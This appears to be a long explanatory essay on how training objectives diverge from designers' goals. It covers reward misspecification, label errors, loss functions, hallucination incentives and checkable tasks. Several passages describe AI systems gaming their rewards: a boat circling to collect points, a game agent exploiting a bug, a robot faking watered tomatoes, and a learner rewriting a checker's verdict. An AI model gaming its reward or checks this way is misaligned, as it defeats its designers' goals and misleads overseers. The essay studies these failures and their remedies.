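Most goals involve many things that people care about, and a designer will rarely list them all. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to the ones left out. In the model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and a person's utility rises with each one. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once. The reward covers only some of them, and the system keeps changing the world until the reward is as high as possible.

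One example is a recommender system, which chooses what users see on a website. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the reward covers only those two.

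Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. This uses up the whole limit and gives a utility of 16. Raising revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two increases utility at first, and it peaks at 20 when all four attributes are at 5. Continuing past this point raises the reward from 10 to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at 0. Utility is then also about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

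Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. As long as an omitted attribute is above that value, the system can lower it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the reward counts. They also prove that the process ends below any given level of utility, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and the possible states above each level of utility form a bounded region. Roughly, the second condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

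That condition can be met through decreasing marginal utility, where each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility than the one before, or through rising opportunity cost, where each extra unit uses more resources. The recommender has rising opportunity cost, because increasing revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the limit and increasing it from 7 to 8 uses 15. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two ideas in a ratio, the utility gained from a little more of an attribute divided by the resources it uses. The condition is met if this ratio never rises and tends towards zero as the attribute increases, the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and the resources used by an extra unit never approach zero.

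Without these conditions, an omission can be harmless. Suppose utility is the sum of two attributes, and that sum cannot exceed 10. A system rewarded only for the first attribute can lower the second indefinitely, but each unit lost from the second allows one more unit of the first, so utility can stay at 10. If the person values the first attribute twice as much as the second, utility can keep rising.

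Omitting an attribute may also do little harm if it does not compete with the rewarded ones, as when skipping the kitchen saves the cleaning robot no time. The damage is limited if the omitted attribute cannot fall very far, as with a kitchen that is merely left uncleaned. The theorems apply only to rewards that keep rising with the attributes they count, so they do not cover a reward given once for a finished job. The model is therefore most worrying for open-ended goals, such as increasing revenue or traffic speed, that compete with everything else for limited time, money or attention.

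### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

A reward can also include the right things and still be wrong. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) distinguish three errors and illustrate them with traffic. A reward has the wrong weights if it counts the right things in the wrong proportions, for instance by penalizing acceleration too little, which increases emissions. It uses the wrong concept if it measures something other than what the designer wants, such as average speed instead of commuting time. It has the wrong scope if it measures the right thing only in some places or at some times. For example, monitoring only a city's highways may push congestion onto local streets.

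Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards in four simulators: road traffic, the response to a COVID-19 epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane along a river. They trained systems of different sizes on each flawed reward and also measured the true reward.

| Simulator | Flaw in the reward | Type of error | Did the true reward fall? |
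|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Charges too little for acceleration | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Charges too little for changing lanes | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Charges too little for harm to health | Weights | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores the political cost of restrictions | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
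| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Concept | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Concept | Yes, gradually |

One of the four rewards with wrong weights did harm, as did three of the four with the wrong concept and the single reward with the wrong scope. Nine hand-made cases are too few to establish that wrong weights are safer than the other errors. The categories also overlap, since ignoring political cost could also count as giving it zero weight.

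In the harmful cases, more capable systems usually did worse by the true reward. The researchers mainly varied the size of the neural network, with the largest between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest. When the reward was average speed, small networks let the self-driving cars merge onto the highway, and only networks above a certain size blocked the slip road. In the epidemic, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were visibly ill. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the reward did not account for the political damage.

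Increasing other kinds of capability had similar effects. When the cars could control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. The true reward also fell slightly when more infection testing gave the epidemic system better information. In Riverraid, training for longer on the reward that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though Pan and colleagues list this flaw as harmless.

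The penalty for shooting in Riverraid is an exception. The flawed reward favoured staying alive while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score, which players increase partly by destroying enemies. Larger networks shot less but steered better, so they survived longer and scored points by passing checkpoints. The flawed reward worked because it encouraged better steering, which also raised the score. However, some systems found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game carried on.

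Harm occurred in some pairs even though the two rewards were positively correlated. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation early in training and again when the proxy reward peaked. It was lower at the peak but usually still high, and only the average-speed reward correlated negatively with its goal. No harm occurred in the pairs with the highest correlations, so correlation gives some information about the risk, but a moderately high value does not rule it out.

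### Which tasks invite which error

A reward can express the wrong concept and still seem reasonable, as it did in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game gives points only for hitting targets laid out along the course, not for progress round it. The researchers trusted the score enough to include the game in a set of tests for racing games. When people play, the score mostly reflects racing, because they try to finish the race and hit targets on the way. The trained boat instead circled a lagoon hitting targets, and it scored well even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

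The boat can finish a race only once, but the targets reappear, so a system can keep collecting the substitute reward without achieving the goal. A bonus for finishing would help only if it outweighed all the points the boat could gain by circling for the rest of the game. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind interpret the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, which guides learning towards the goal, like the Lego arm's rewards for intermediate steps. Designers tend to add such rewards when a task's goal is reached late or rarely.

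Driving rewards are easy to weight wrongly because a good drive involves many things with no common unit. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They checked whether each reward ranked a car that stays parked above one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Of the nine rewards for which they could work this out, seven ranked the crash higher. In a lecture, Knox shows how this can happen. A car that earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for crashing totals 3, while a parked car gets 0.

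One published reward in the lecture gives up to 1 per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset the penalty for a crash. Another gives 1 for getting through a junction and subtracts 10 for a collision. Ignoring a small penalty for each step, attempting the junction earns more on average than staying still as long as fewer than one attempt in eleven ends in a crash.

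The second kind of calculation finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same reward on average. Knox and colleagues compared these rates with estimates for human drivers. Even under the most cautious of the nine reward functions, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would earn more by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply. Researchers also have a reason to keep crash penalties low, because a high penalty can teach an unskilled system never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a low penalty and raise it to its proper level as the system improves.

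Progress is easy to measure but can easily be the wrong thing to reward. An obvious reward is the share of the route that the car completes. Under this reward, a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they begin. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second taxi. Passengers value being somewhere useful, and how useful a place is depends on their plans, which the car has no information about. Similarly, the reward functions in 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, although a good driver sometimes has to move over.

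A reward based on a single trip will also miss driving's effects on pedestrians, other drivers, nearby residents and the climate, and the weight each deserves may vary from place to place. A reward for progress that ignores the passengers encourages harsh acceleration. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money, which would put these effects on one scale. Governments already do this for small risks of death, and the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. But someone still has to identify every effect and find out what people would pay to have or avoid it.

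Knox and colleagues offer eight checks for finding such errors, including the comparison with a parked car. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds no other general method for validating driving rewards and argues that people cannot do all eight checks by hand in a domain this complex. To check whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour, for example, someone has to think of the behaviour first.

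### Treating the written reward as evidence

These results show how much can go wrong if a system takes the written reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the reward as evidence about what the designer wants. A designer normally writes a reward that works in the situations they have in mind. The reward is therefore informative about what they want in those situations, but its values elsewhere may be accidental.

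Their method considers many candidates for the true reward. For each candidate, it assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the true reward earned by the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each candidate.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass, and tests it on a map of grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered. A reward that heavily penalises lava and one that ignores it fit the evidence equally well, since both lead to the same behaviour on the original map, so the robot remains uncertain about lava. It samples several plausible rewards and chooses the route that scores highest when each step is given the lowest reward any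 of them assigns. Only differences in reward matter, so the method also needs a point of comparison, and in experiments the average behaviour on the training map worked best.

In simple simulations, robots using this method reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, the robots had no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. They still avoided lava when the designer's reward was based directly on these numbers, but did worse when it depended on a classifier whose only categories were grass, dirt and target, since the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

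The method requires information about the environment the designer had in mind and a list of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. It also has to solve a planning problem many times, which is slow in complex environments. The robot avoids everything unfamiliar, so it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer when it is unsure. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) develops a similar idea. It traces bad rewards to users' mistaken beliefs about the system and uses these likely causes to choose better questions.

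A more serious problem is that the method assumes the written reward produces roughly the behaviour the designer wants in the training environment. This was false for the boat race, because the lagoon was part of the course on which the boat trained. Since the score favours circling there, inverse reward design would infer that the designer probably wanted the boat to circle. The same problem arises with a driving reward that penalises crashes too little on ordinary roads. The method therefore protects against situations the designer did not foresee, but not against misjudging the consequences of a reward in familiar ones.

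### Repairing a reward with feedback

Another response is to keep correcting the reward. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person can replace the reward at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that currently offer the most utility for the resources they use. This guarantees improvement until those attributes are no more valuable than the best of the omitted ones. The guarantee holds only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in, and doesn't waste resources. If the system might waste resources, the only way to guarantee against loss is to switch it off immediately. The person also has to know which omitted attributes have become important.

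*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that requires less from the person. It keeps the written reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, the researchers train a policy on the current reward and pair records of its behaviour with records from a reference policy, such as one that copies existing practice. A person chooses the better record in each pair, and the researchers adjust the correction to fit these choices.

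Many corrections could fit the same choices, so the method favours small and specific ones. Where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method tends to leave the reward unchanged. Where the ranking is wrong, it tends to lower the reward for the worse behaviour instead of raising it for the better one. This suits flaws like the lagoon, where the reward for something bad is too high. Both tendencies weaken over later rounds, so the method can also correct other kinds of flaw.

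The researchers tested it on the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators and on a small garden where a robot should water tomatoes. In the garden, standing on the sprinkler makes every tomato look watered, and the written reward counts them all as watered. Across the four tasks, the repaired rewards led to final policies at least as good as those from any alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch. Unlike inverse reward design, the method worked even though the written reward led to bad behaviour in training. It also matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was an untrained network.

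Which of two rewards counts as flawed depends on whose goal the system should serve. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues took the viewpoint of a patient with little money, so they treated low cost as the true reward and low health risk as the flawed one. The repair study reversed this, with health as the true goal and cost as the flawed one.

The repair study simulated the person's choices using the true reward, with some random error. A real person would find choosing much harder, because they would have to decide which of two insulin records was better when each covers 20 days of treatment in 5,760 five-minute steps. Someone who had not thought about the political cost of restrictions might also fail to mark down an epidemic policy that ignored it, and the repaired reward would then still omit that cost.

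The method's theoretical guarantee is modest too. If the choices are error-free and other idealised assumptions hold, the policy does at least as well as the reference policy once it stops changing between rounds. The guarantee does not cover harder training on the final repaired reward. Longer training on that reward did no harm in the traffic and epidemic tasks, but it eventually made results worse in the insulin task.

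## Learning from examples: labels, demonstrations and text

When a goal is hard to write as a reward, a designer can often show it through examples. Almost anyone can label a thousand photographs by whether they show a dog, even though nobody could write a rule that picks out every photograph of one. Training then scores a system by how closely its answers match the examples, so the score fits the goal only as well as the examples do.

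In supervised learning, the score used for training can diverge from the designer's goal at any of several steps. Suppose a US hospital wants to offer extra nursing to the patients it would help most. It can't observe this benefit in advance, so it decides to predict how much care each patient will need. As a label for that need, it uses how much each patient cost, which is recorded in insurance claims. Training then reduces the loss, which is the gap between predicted and actual spending. Finally, the hospital applies the trained model to next year's patients, who may differ from those in the records.

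### Choosing what to predict

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that worked this way. By industry estimates, US health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In the system studied, patients whose predicted spending was above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a care programme, and a doctor decided whether those between the 55th and 97th percentiles qualified.

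The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, along with their later diagnoses, test results and spending, so they could compare the score with both the outcome it predicted and the programme's goal.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar medical costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, probably because of barriers to getting care, distrust of the health system and discrimination. An accurate prediction of spending therefore understates how ill Black patients are, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input. Obermeyer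 and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed, which raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's own data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
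|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are plausible, and the predictions correlate strongly, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Predictions that correlate strongly over a whole population can still differ greatly for some of the people in it.

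The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with spending cut this excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%, with no change to the learning algorithm. The repair was easy because the records already contained diagnoses, so the researchers could measure what spending left out.

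Illness still only approximates the goal, which is to enrol the patients the programme would help most. Health systems assume that these are the sickest patients. No label can record the benefit directly, because nobody can observe how the same patient fares both with and without the programme.

### Errors in the recorded label

Even a label that measures the right quantity can be wrong. Researchers have studied these errors mainly in test sets, which developers use to score finished systems, so error rates in training data may differ.

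*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten standard test sets. The rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% in QuickDraw (sketches), and was 5.8% in ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories). An algorithm flagged labels that were unlikely according to a trained model's predictions, and five crowd workers examined each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest sets. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag.

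In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use as a test set. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice the estimate from an earlier, less complete check. A third of the images showed objects from several categories, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The original label usually came from the search query that had found the image. One image labelled as a Saharan horned viper showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost identical. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

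The error rate also depends on who does the checking. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling with one from 2020 and found only 86% agreement between them on whether each image's original label was right. The error rate was 11.1% in the new relabelling, after Guo set aside uncertain cases, and 15.7% in the older one.

Wrong labels matter more as systems improve, because they make up a growing share of apparent failures. Guo tested 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Among those with a settled annotation, 61% had a wrong label. The same has happened with language models. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited 152 cases from physics tests built from public sources. They blamed the test or its grader for 148 and the model for four. Removing flawed questions and correcting the grading raised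 average scores by 46 percentage points. Bad labels also spread because developers copy them into later tests, as Land (2026) points out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

Wrong labels can also hide real failures. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up fifteen popular tests in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* and found that the leading models of the time still failed some elementary word problems. On the original tests, readers could easily have put such failures down to label noise.

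In training, the effect of wrong labels depends on whether they are random. Suppose a case is positive with probability η, and each label has a probability e of being flipped. The label is then positive with probability

η(1 − e) + (1 − η)e = e + η(1 − 2e)

If a binary label is positive with probability η and is then flipped at random with probability e, where e is below one half, the probability of a positive label after flipping is above one half exactly when η is. Random flips therefore leave the more likely answer unchanged, and a system with enough data can still learn it even if 30% of the labels are wrong.

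Systematic errors do not cancel out like this. If annotators always label sidewinders as vipers, the system with the lowest loss will do so too. Northcutt and colleagues found that most errors in their test sets were systematic. On mislabelled images, larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. Figures from Volkov and colleagues fit this pattern. EVA-02, a classifier trained with ImageNet's labels, was right on 92% of images with a single category, against 78% for the general-purpose model GPT-5.4. Among those images whose original label was wrong, EVA-02 was right 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 46%.

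Mislabelled examples can therefore help to show whether a system has learned the goal or only how to score well. For *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), experts corrected 211 labels in a test that asks which meaning of a word a sentence uses. The corrections changed 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, so it had not simply memorised the published answers. By contrast, one leading reward model, a network that predicts how good people will think an output is, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels that Land detected, while similar models agreed with 38%. This suggests that its developers had trained it on the tests or tuned it to them.

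### When a lower loss means fewer errors

Even with perfect labels, training usually minimises a smooth surrogate instead of the error rate. A common surrogate is the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the system gives to the right answer.

Choosing the classifier with the lower log loss can mean choosing the one that makes more errors. Suppose two classifiers answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 every time, so it is 100% accurate, and its average log loss is 0.67. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.40 on the other, so it is 90% accurate, but its average log loss is 0.10.

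A low log loss guarantees few errors, but a classifier can have a high log loss without making many. A classifier gets a question wrong only if it gives the right answer a probability of one half or less, which adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to its total loss. The confident classifier, with a total loss of about 1.0, can therefore make at most one error. The hesitant classifier's total of 6.7 would allow up to nine, but it makes none.

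Usually, no classifier can be right every time, because the inputs do not determine the answer. The important quantity is then the gap between the loss and the lowest possible loss. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows when closing this gap also minimises errors. The paper considers classifiers that output a score, where positive means yes and negative means no. The margin m is the score if the right answer is yes and minus the score if it is no, so m is positive when the classifier is right. The loss depends only on m.

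Their condition is called classification calibration. Take any group of similar cases in which one answer is more common than the other. The loss is classification-calibrated if a score on the wrong side, or exactly at zero, always has a higher average loss than the best available score. Bartlett and colleagues prove that

ψ(R − R\*) ≤ L − L\*

where R is the error rate, L is the average loss, and R\* and L\* are the lowest possible values of each. The function ψ depends on the loss. If the loss is calibrated, the error rate must approach its minimum as the loss does. If it is not, there are situations in which the loss reaches its minimum and the error rate does not.

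The strength of the guarantee depends on the loss function. For the hinge loss, which is 1 − m when m is below 1 and zero otherwise, ψ(θ) = θ, so a loss within 0.01 of its minimum guarantees an error rate within one percentage point of its minimum. For the square of the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ², so a loss within 0.01 of its minimum guarantees only an error rate within ten percentage points of its minimum.

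Most familiar losses are convex, meaning that their curves never bend downwards. A convex loss is calibrated exactly when its curve has a single, downward slope at m = 0. Bartlett and colleagues give an example that fails this test, a loss equal to e^(−2m) when the answer is wrong and e^(−m) when it is right. This loss always falls as the margin grows and is steeper for mistakes, but its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. Suppose 60% of a group of cases are positive, and the classifier raises its score for the group slightly from zero, by d. The loss falls by about d on the positive cases and rises by about 2d on the negative ones, so the average rises by about 0.8d − 0.6d = 0.2d. The lowest average loss is at a score of exactly zero, which favours neither answer. The same happens whenever between one third and two thirds of the cases are positive.

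These results assume unlimited data and a system that can learn any rule. The log loss is calibrated, but if the hesitant and confident classifiers were the only options, minimising it would still pick the less accurate one. If any classifier were allowed, one that gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 on all ten questions would beat them both on log loss and accuracy.

The error rate may itself be a poor match for the goal, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the ten questions ask whether a patient has a disease, five of the patients do, and missing a case is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the probability of disease is p, raising the alarm is worthwhile when 19p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 0.05. The hesitant classifier gives the ill patients 0.51 and the healthy ones 0.49, so all ten are above the threshold and five of the alarms are false.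 The confident classifier is now clearly better, despite being less accurate, because its one mistake leads to at most one false alarm. If the patient it misjudged is ill, a probability of 0.40 is still high enough to raise the alarm.

The log loss suits such problems because its average is lowest when the classifier reports the true probability, which a doctor can compare with any threshold. The average hinge loss is lowest at a score of 1 or −1, depending only on which answer is more likely, so the best score is the same for a 51% chance of disease as for a 99% chance. The hinge loss is more tightly linked to the error rate, but it loses information that matters when some errors are worse than others.

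### Is supervised learning the closest match?

Supervised learning probably gives a closer match between score and goal than other kinds of training. A label gives a score for every possible answer, whereas a reward covers only the action taken. A supervised system also does not choose its inputs, so an image classifier cannot select mislabelled photographs to train on, whereas the boat in CoastRunners could keep circling in its lagoon.

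A fixed set of inputs limits the harm that wrong labels can do. If 12% of labels are wrong, a classifier's accuracy by those labels can differ from its true accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. If one classifier beats another by more than 24 points, correcting the labels cannot reverse their order. In reinforcement learning, the harm from a flaw in the reward function that affects 12% of situations has no such limit, because a policy can learn to stay in those situations.

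The limit does not cover labels that measure the wrong quantity. Even if every spending figure in the hospital's records were accurate, the ranking of patients would still be biased.

Learning from labels also assumes that later cases resemble the labelled ones. All ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested did worse when the object was a toy, a drawing or some other imitation, and one classifier dropped almost ten points. A system may also have learned a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

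Predictions that influence what they predict are another exception. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that policing algorithms predict recorded crime, which partly reflects how closely police watch each group. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but 60% of patrols go to the northern one, and police record crime in proportion to their patrols. The northern district then has 60% of recorded crime. A system trained on these records predicts the same share for next year, and the city again sends 60% of its patrols there. The new records match the prediction, so retraining on them doesn't correct the system, even though the districts have equal crime.

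A prediction can also lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. If extra nursing keeps a high-risk patient well, the next year's records show someone who needed little care. A system retrained on those records could learn to give similar patients low scores, and the hospital would then withdraw the nursing that had kept them well. Obermeyer and colleagues had to rule out a large effect of this kind before they could use patients' later health to judge the algorithm. In both examples, the system's outputs affect the inputs and labels it later learns from.

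### Copying a demonstrator

Imitation uses the same losses, but the label is what the demonstrator did, which may not be what they should have done. The loss is lowest when the system reproduces the demonstrator's habits and mistakes as well as their skills, so it increases wherever the system acts better than the demonstrator.

Random mistakes are again less harmful than systematic ones. If a driver takes a wrong turning at random one time in ten, a system that always copies the driver's most frequent choice avoids the mistake. If the driver always speeds on a certain road, the system will speed there too.

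The choice of loss can also make a system learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose half of the demonstrators pass a tree on the left and half on the right. The steering angle with the lowest squared loss is the average of the two, which leads straight into the tree. A system that learns the probability of each manoeuvre and then picks one avoids this.

A more general problem is that demonstrations cover only the situations that the demonstrator got into. The learner's own mistakes may take it somewhere else, where the loss never tested it. Suppose a system makes a mistake on 1% of steps in familiar situations. If it recovers at once, it has about one bad step in every hundred. If every mistake instead leaves it permanently lost, the expected number of bad steps in a run of T steps is

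(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99ᵀ)

This comes to about 0.5 bad steps in a run of ten, 2 in a run of twenty and 37 in a run of a hundred. In short runs, doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of bad steps. The training loss is the same whether or not the system can recover from mistakes, so a low loss on demonstrations is much better evidence about tasks that are short or allow easy recovery than about long tasks in which mistakes are hard to undo.

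Designers can reduce the problem with dataset aggregation, which lets the learner act and asks the demonstrator what they would have done in the situations it reaches. The score then covers the learner's own behaviour. This takes much more of the demonstrator's time, and it can be dangerous if the learner has to practise on a real road while it still drives badly.

### Likely text and true text

A language model first learns to imitate text. At each point, the loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the next word, and the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the text. The text was written by a vast number of people with different aims, some of whom were mistaken, joking or writing fiction.

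The likely continuation of a text may be neither true nor helpful. If people repeat a misconception more often than they correct it, the misconception is the more likely continuation. A question on a web page may be followed by more questions instead of an answer. A language model's output also becomes part of its input, so an early mistake can lead to others, as it can in driving.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models would produce falsehoods even if they learned from text with no errors. Their main example is a fact with no pattern behind it, such as a little-known person's birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

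The loss explains why a model would learn to do this. Suppose the training text often gives people's birthdays and hardly ever says that a birthday is unknown. For someone who doesn't appear in the training text, the model minimises its expected loss by spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates, which gives a loss of ln 365, or 5.9. If it gave "I don't know" a probability of 99% and divided the rest evenly among the dates, its loss on the true date would be ln 36,500, or 10.5. Training therefore favours naming a date, which will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

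Kalai and colleagues use the share of training facts that appear exactly once to estimate how often such errors should occur. This share is a standard estimate, due to Alan Turing, of the chance that the next fact will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays. The exact bound is lower because it subtracts several terms, including one that shrinks as the training data grows. For a well-calibrated model in this example, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 8% with a million training examples and at least 18% with a hundred million.

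The argument extends to other kinds of error. Any language model can be used as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model generates errors at least about twice as often as this classifier misclassifies statements from an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns that distinguish valid spellings from invalid ones. No pattern distinguishes a true birthday from a false one, so the classifier has to guess.

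The bound applies to models that are weakly calibrated, meaning that the statements a model considers fairly likely make up about the same share of its output as of the training text. Training on the log loss tends to produce this calibration, since otherwise rescaling some of the probabilities would lower the loss. A program that looked up answers in a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never state a falsehood, but it would match human text poorly.

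If the training text contains no errors, a model that matches it perfectly makes none either. The lowest possible loss therefore fits the goal of truthfulness, but reaching it would take an impractical amount of data. A model that hasn't reached it can lower its loss by guessing more. This resembles the choice between the hesitant and the confident classifier, where the loss was reliable near its minimum but misleading further away.

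### Grading that rewards guessing

After this first stage, developers train a language model further, partly on people's preferences, which removes many errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that confident guessing survives because of how developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better however small p is. On 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that always guesses would earn about 3 points and state about 997 falsehoods, while a model that always answered "I don't know" would earn 0.

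Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric such an answer could still score below a response containing some falsehoods. Developers compare models by their scores on these tests and keep the changes that raise them, which is a form of optimisation even when the tests are not training rewards.

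The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, tell the model about it in the question, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer that is 60% likely to be right earns −3 on average, and one that is 95% likely to be right earns 0.5. This is the same reasoning as for the disease alarm, where unequal costs moved the threshold away from one half. Ideally, the penalty would match the harm that a wrong answer does, but this varies with the user and the task. Kalai and colleagues think that even an arbitrary threshold is useful if the instructions state it, because a single model can then adapt to any threshold.

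The remedy requires the model to have some measure of its own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues reproduce data from OpenAI showing that GPT-4 had such a measure before reinforcement learning, when its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. Reinforcement learning made those probabilities less reliable.

Later work accepts the arithmetic but adds other causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models can have the same effect as tests, because training shifts a model towards detailed fabrications if the reward model favours long and confident answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents two other explanations alongside grading. The first is that people prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their judgements rewards agreement over truth. The second is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language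 model can match the truth on every input. That proof is compatible with the example of the database program, because "I don't know" also fails to match the truth, although Kalai and colleagues don't count it as an error. The accounts differ mainly in what they imply developers should do. New scoring rules would remove the incentive to guess on tests but would not change what human judges prefer.

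Penalties for wrong answers also require accurate answer keys. Suppose 12% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, as in ImageNet, and the penalty is 9 points. A model that knows every true answer would earn 1 point on 88% of the questions and lose 9 on the rest, for an average of −0.2 per question, so it would score higher by answering "I don't know" every time.

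## Tasks whose success can be checked or measured

Grading with an answer key is only as accurate as the key, but some tasks can be graded without one. A program can check a finished sudoku without knowing the solution, because the rules define a correct grid. Developers use such programs, called checkers, to train language models in mathematics and programming, and call the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A checker can score a model's solution even if no person has thought of it before.

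### What makes a task checkable

Training can rely on a checker's verdict if four conditions hold:

- A rule says, for every possible result, whether it counts as success.
- The checker sees everything that the rule depends on.
- Each check is cheap enough to run on every attempt.
- The learner can affect the verdict only by producing a better or worse result.

Sudoku meets all four if the checking rule is complete. A checker that examined only the rows, columns and boxes would accept the same valid grid for every puzzle, so it must also confirm that the printed clues are unchanged.

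The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) gives a similar list. Its "law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five properties help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Speed, scale and ranking make training easier without bringing the reward closer to the goal. The CoastRunners score had all three and was still a poor match for racing. The list also omits resistance to tampering, and a fast, accurate checker is no use if the learner can rewrite its verdict.

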